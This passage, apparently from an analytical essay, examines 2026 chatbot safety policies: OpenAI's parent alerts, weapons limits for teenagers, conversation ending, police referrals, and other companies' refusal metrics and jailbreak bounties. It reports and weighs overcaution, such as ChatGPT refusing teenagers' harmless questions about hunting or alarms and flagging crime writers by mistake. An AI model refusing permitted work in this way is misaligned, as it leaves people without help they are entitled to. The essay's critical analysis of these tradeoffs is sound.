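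The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. Four alerts are thin evidence for that, but such a design would make some sense. Signs that recur over several weeks are less likely to be a joke or a line from a story, and a false alarm sent to a parent can do harm that a helpline banner can't, because it may reveal something the teenager had good reason not to say at home. But such a system would miss a first disclosure, however explicit. Channel NewsAsia reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so an hour of explicit messages is more than four days' average use.

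OpenAI and the institute both have interests at stake. OpenAI is marketing the product to families. The institute takes money from industry, and Engadget notes that its funders include the OpenAI Foundation. If anything, that gives the institute a reason to go easy on OpenAI. The institute says its funders have no influence on its findings.

### Rules that disregard the reason for asking

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on ChatGPT's answers about violence. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, and will not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker obtained the weapons. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims and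 communities.

Under this rule, users gain nothing by lying about their purpose, because a historian and a person planning an attack get the same restricted answer. OpenAI applies the limits even to facts that are available elsewhere online, which both can still find with some effort. The rule mainly denies them the chatbot's help in gathering scattered details into one account and comparing them.

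Teenagers face a broader limit. ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems if someone could misuse it, even when the question looks harmless and nothing suggests violent intent. A sixteen-year-old who hunts with her father or wants to know how her home alarm works may get a worse answer than before.

By the refusal rule, this limit makes sense only if OpenAI considers the possible harm enormous compared with the inconvenience. If one in 100,000 teenagers who ask such questions is planning an attack, a full answer to that one person would have to do about 100,000 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A school shooting could easily be that bad, but most answers wouldn't decide whether it happened, which lowers the expected harm of answering. The limit also applies only to accounts ChatGPT has identified as teenagers', so errors in age prediction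 can leave teenagers without it or impose it on adults.

Adults can also get less detailed answers if their recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's announcement, says ChatGPT will then be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. This applies the idea behind the safety summaries to weapons, and it is much narrower than the rule for teenagers because it applies only after a sign of danger.

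ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several conversations, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The user can't get around the pause by rewording a question, but can still go to another chatbot.

Both measures are severe for someone flagged by mistake. A classifier might flag a crime writer as fixated for working on the same murder for weeks, and players of fantasy games had already complained about the much milder safety router. People who are thinking about killing others may also be suicidal, and cutting them off could leave them alone at the worst moment. OpenAI says it is developing these interventions with experts in mental health and violence prevention. In November it announced interventions against child sexual abuse that interrupt harmful behaviour and also point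 people towards help, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Pointing people towards help would be sensible in conversations about violence too.

The October rules were due to take effect over the following weeks, so there are no results yet. OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would be most useful if it included how many conversations ChatGPT ended, how many of those a human reviewer later judged harmless, and how many paused users appealed.

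### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every five million of its billion weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so the number could be a sharp increase or a fall from earlier quarters. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

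OpenAI refers a case when it finds credible and imminent planning of an attack. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how difficult that judgement is. According to Head Topics, OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 after repeated questions about gun violence, but did not tell the police. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, told the British inquiry that OpenAI had not identified planning that met its threshold at the time, and that the process had improved since.

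The safeguard detected something in that case and OpenAI closed the account, which in hindsight was too little. A lower threshold for referrals would have brought the case to the police, but it would also have sent officers to the homes of more people who had only written something alarming. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many suspended accounts resemble this one, so we can't say how many such visits there would be for each attack prevented.

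Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The company says it is also working on alerts for paused accounts.

### What other companies have documented

Anthropic has published fewer changes for sensitive conversations than OpenAI, but its figures are more useful in one respect. It reported both how often Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to clearly concerning messages about suicide and self-harm and how often it refused harmless ones. Readers can therefore see whether a model became safer by refusing more, which OpenAI's figures for the safety summaries don't allow. Anthropic also published an actual rate for conversations of several turns, reporting that the model responded appropriately in 86% of them, compared with 98.6% of the clearly concerning single messages. But each company designed its own tests,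 so the results can't show which chatbot is safer.

The companies also made different choices about age. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. OpenAI admits teenagers with restrictions, and its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping them away until adulthood would leave them less prepared for a technology they will need. Character.AI, whose users talk mainly to invented characters, first restricted what those characters could say to minors and then, in November 2025, ended open-ended chat for under-18s. The company therefore no longer has to tell a dangerous story from a harmless one for the minors it identifies. The change also takes open-ended chat away from teenagers who used it without trouble, while those who enter a false age keep it.

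Google doesn't appear to have released before-and-after figures for Gemini's practice of sending high-risk users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation.

An outside test suggests that, despite these differences, the companies' chatbots had much the same weakness. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford Medicine laboratory assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had improved on explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. Developers seem to have first fixed the problems that were easiest to define and measure. All four products have changed since the test.

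Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, could help find the remaining ones, but no major developer appears to run a standing bounty for failures in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. The published bounties mostly cover other problems. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against its weapons filters. OpenAI's general bounty excluded problems with the content of the model's answers when it opened in 2023.

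One practical reason is that a company can write ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons and check whether an attacker got them answered, but a successful attack on a conversation about despair is much harder to define. The same reply may comfort one person and harm another, and the failure may build up over many messages with no single bad answer. A bounty might also tempt people to publish what they find once they have been paid, or tempt someone who is unwell to test the chatbot on themselves.

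These problems don't seem impossible to solve. A company could invite clinicians rather than the general public, pay for complete conversations instead of prompts, and have a second group of clinicians judge them without knowing who wrote them. The Mindgard case shows why a private route would be useful. OpenAI announced its extra protections after a broadcaster got in touch, and by then the original instruction had spread widely.
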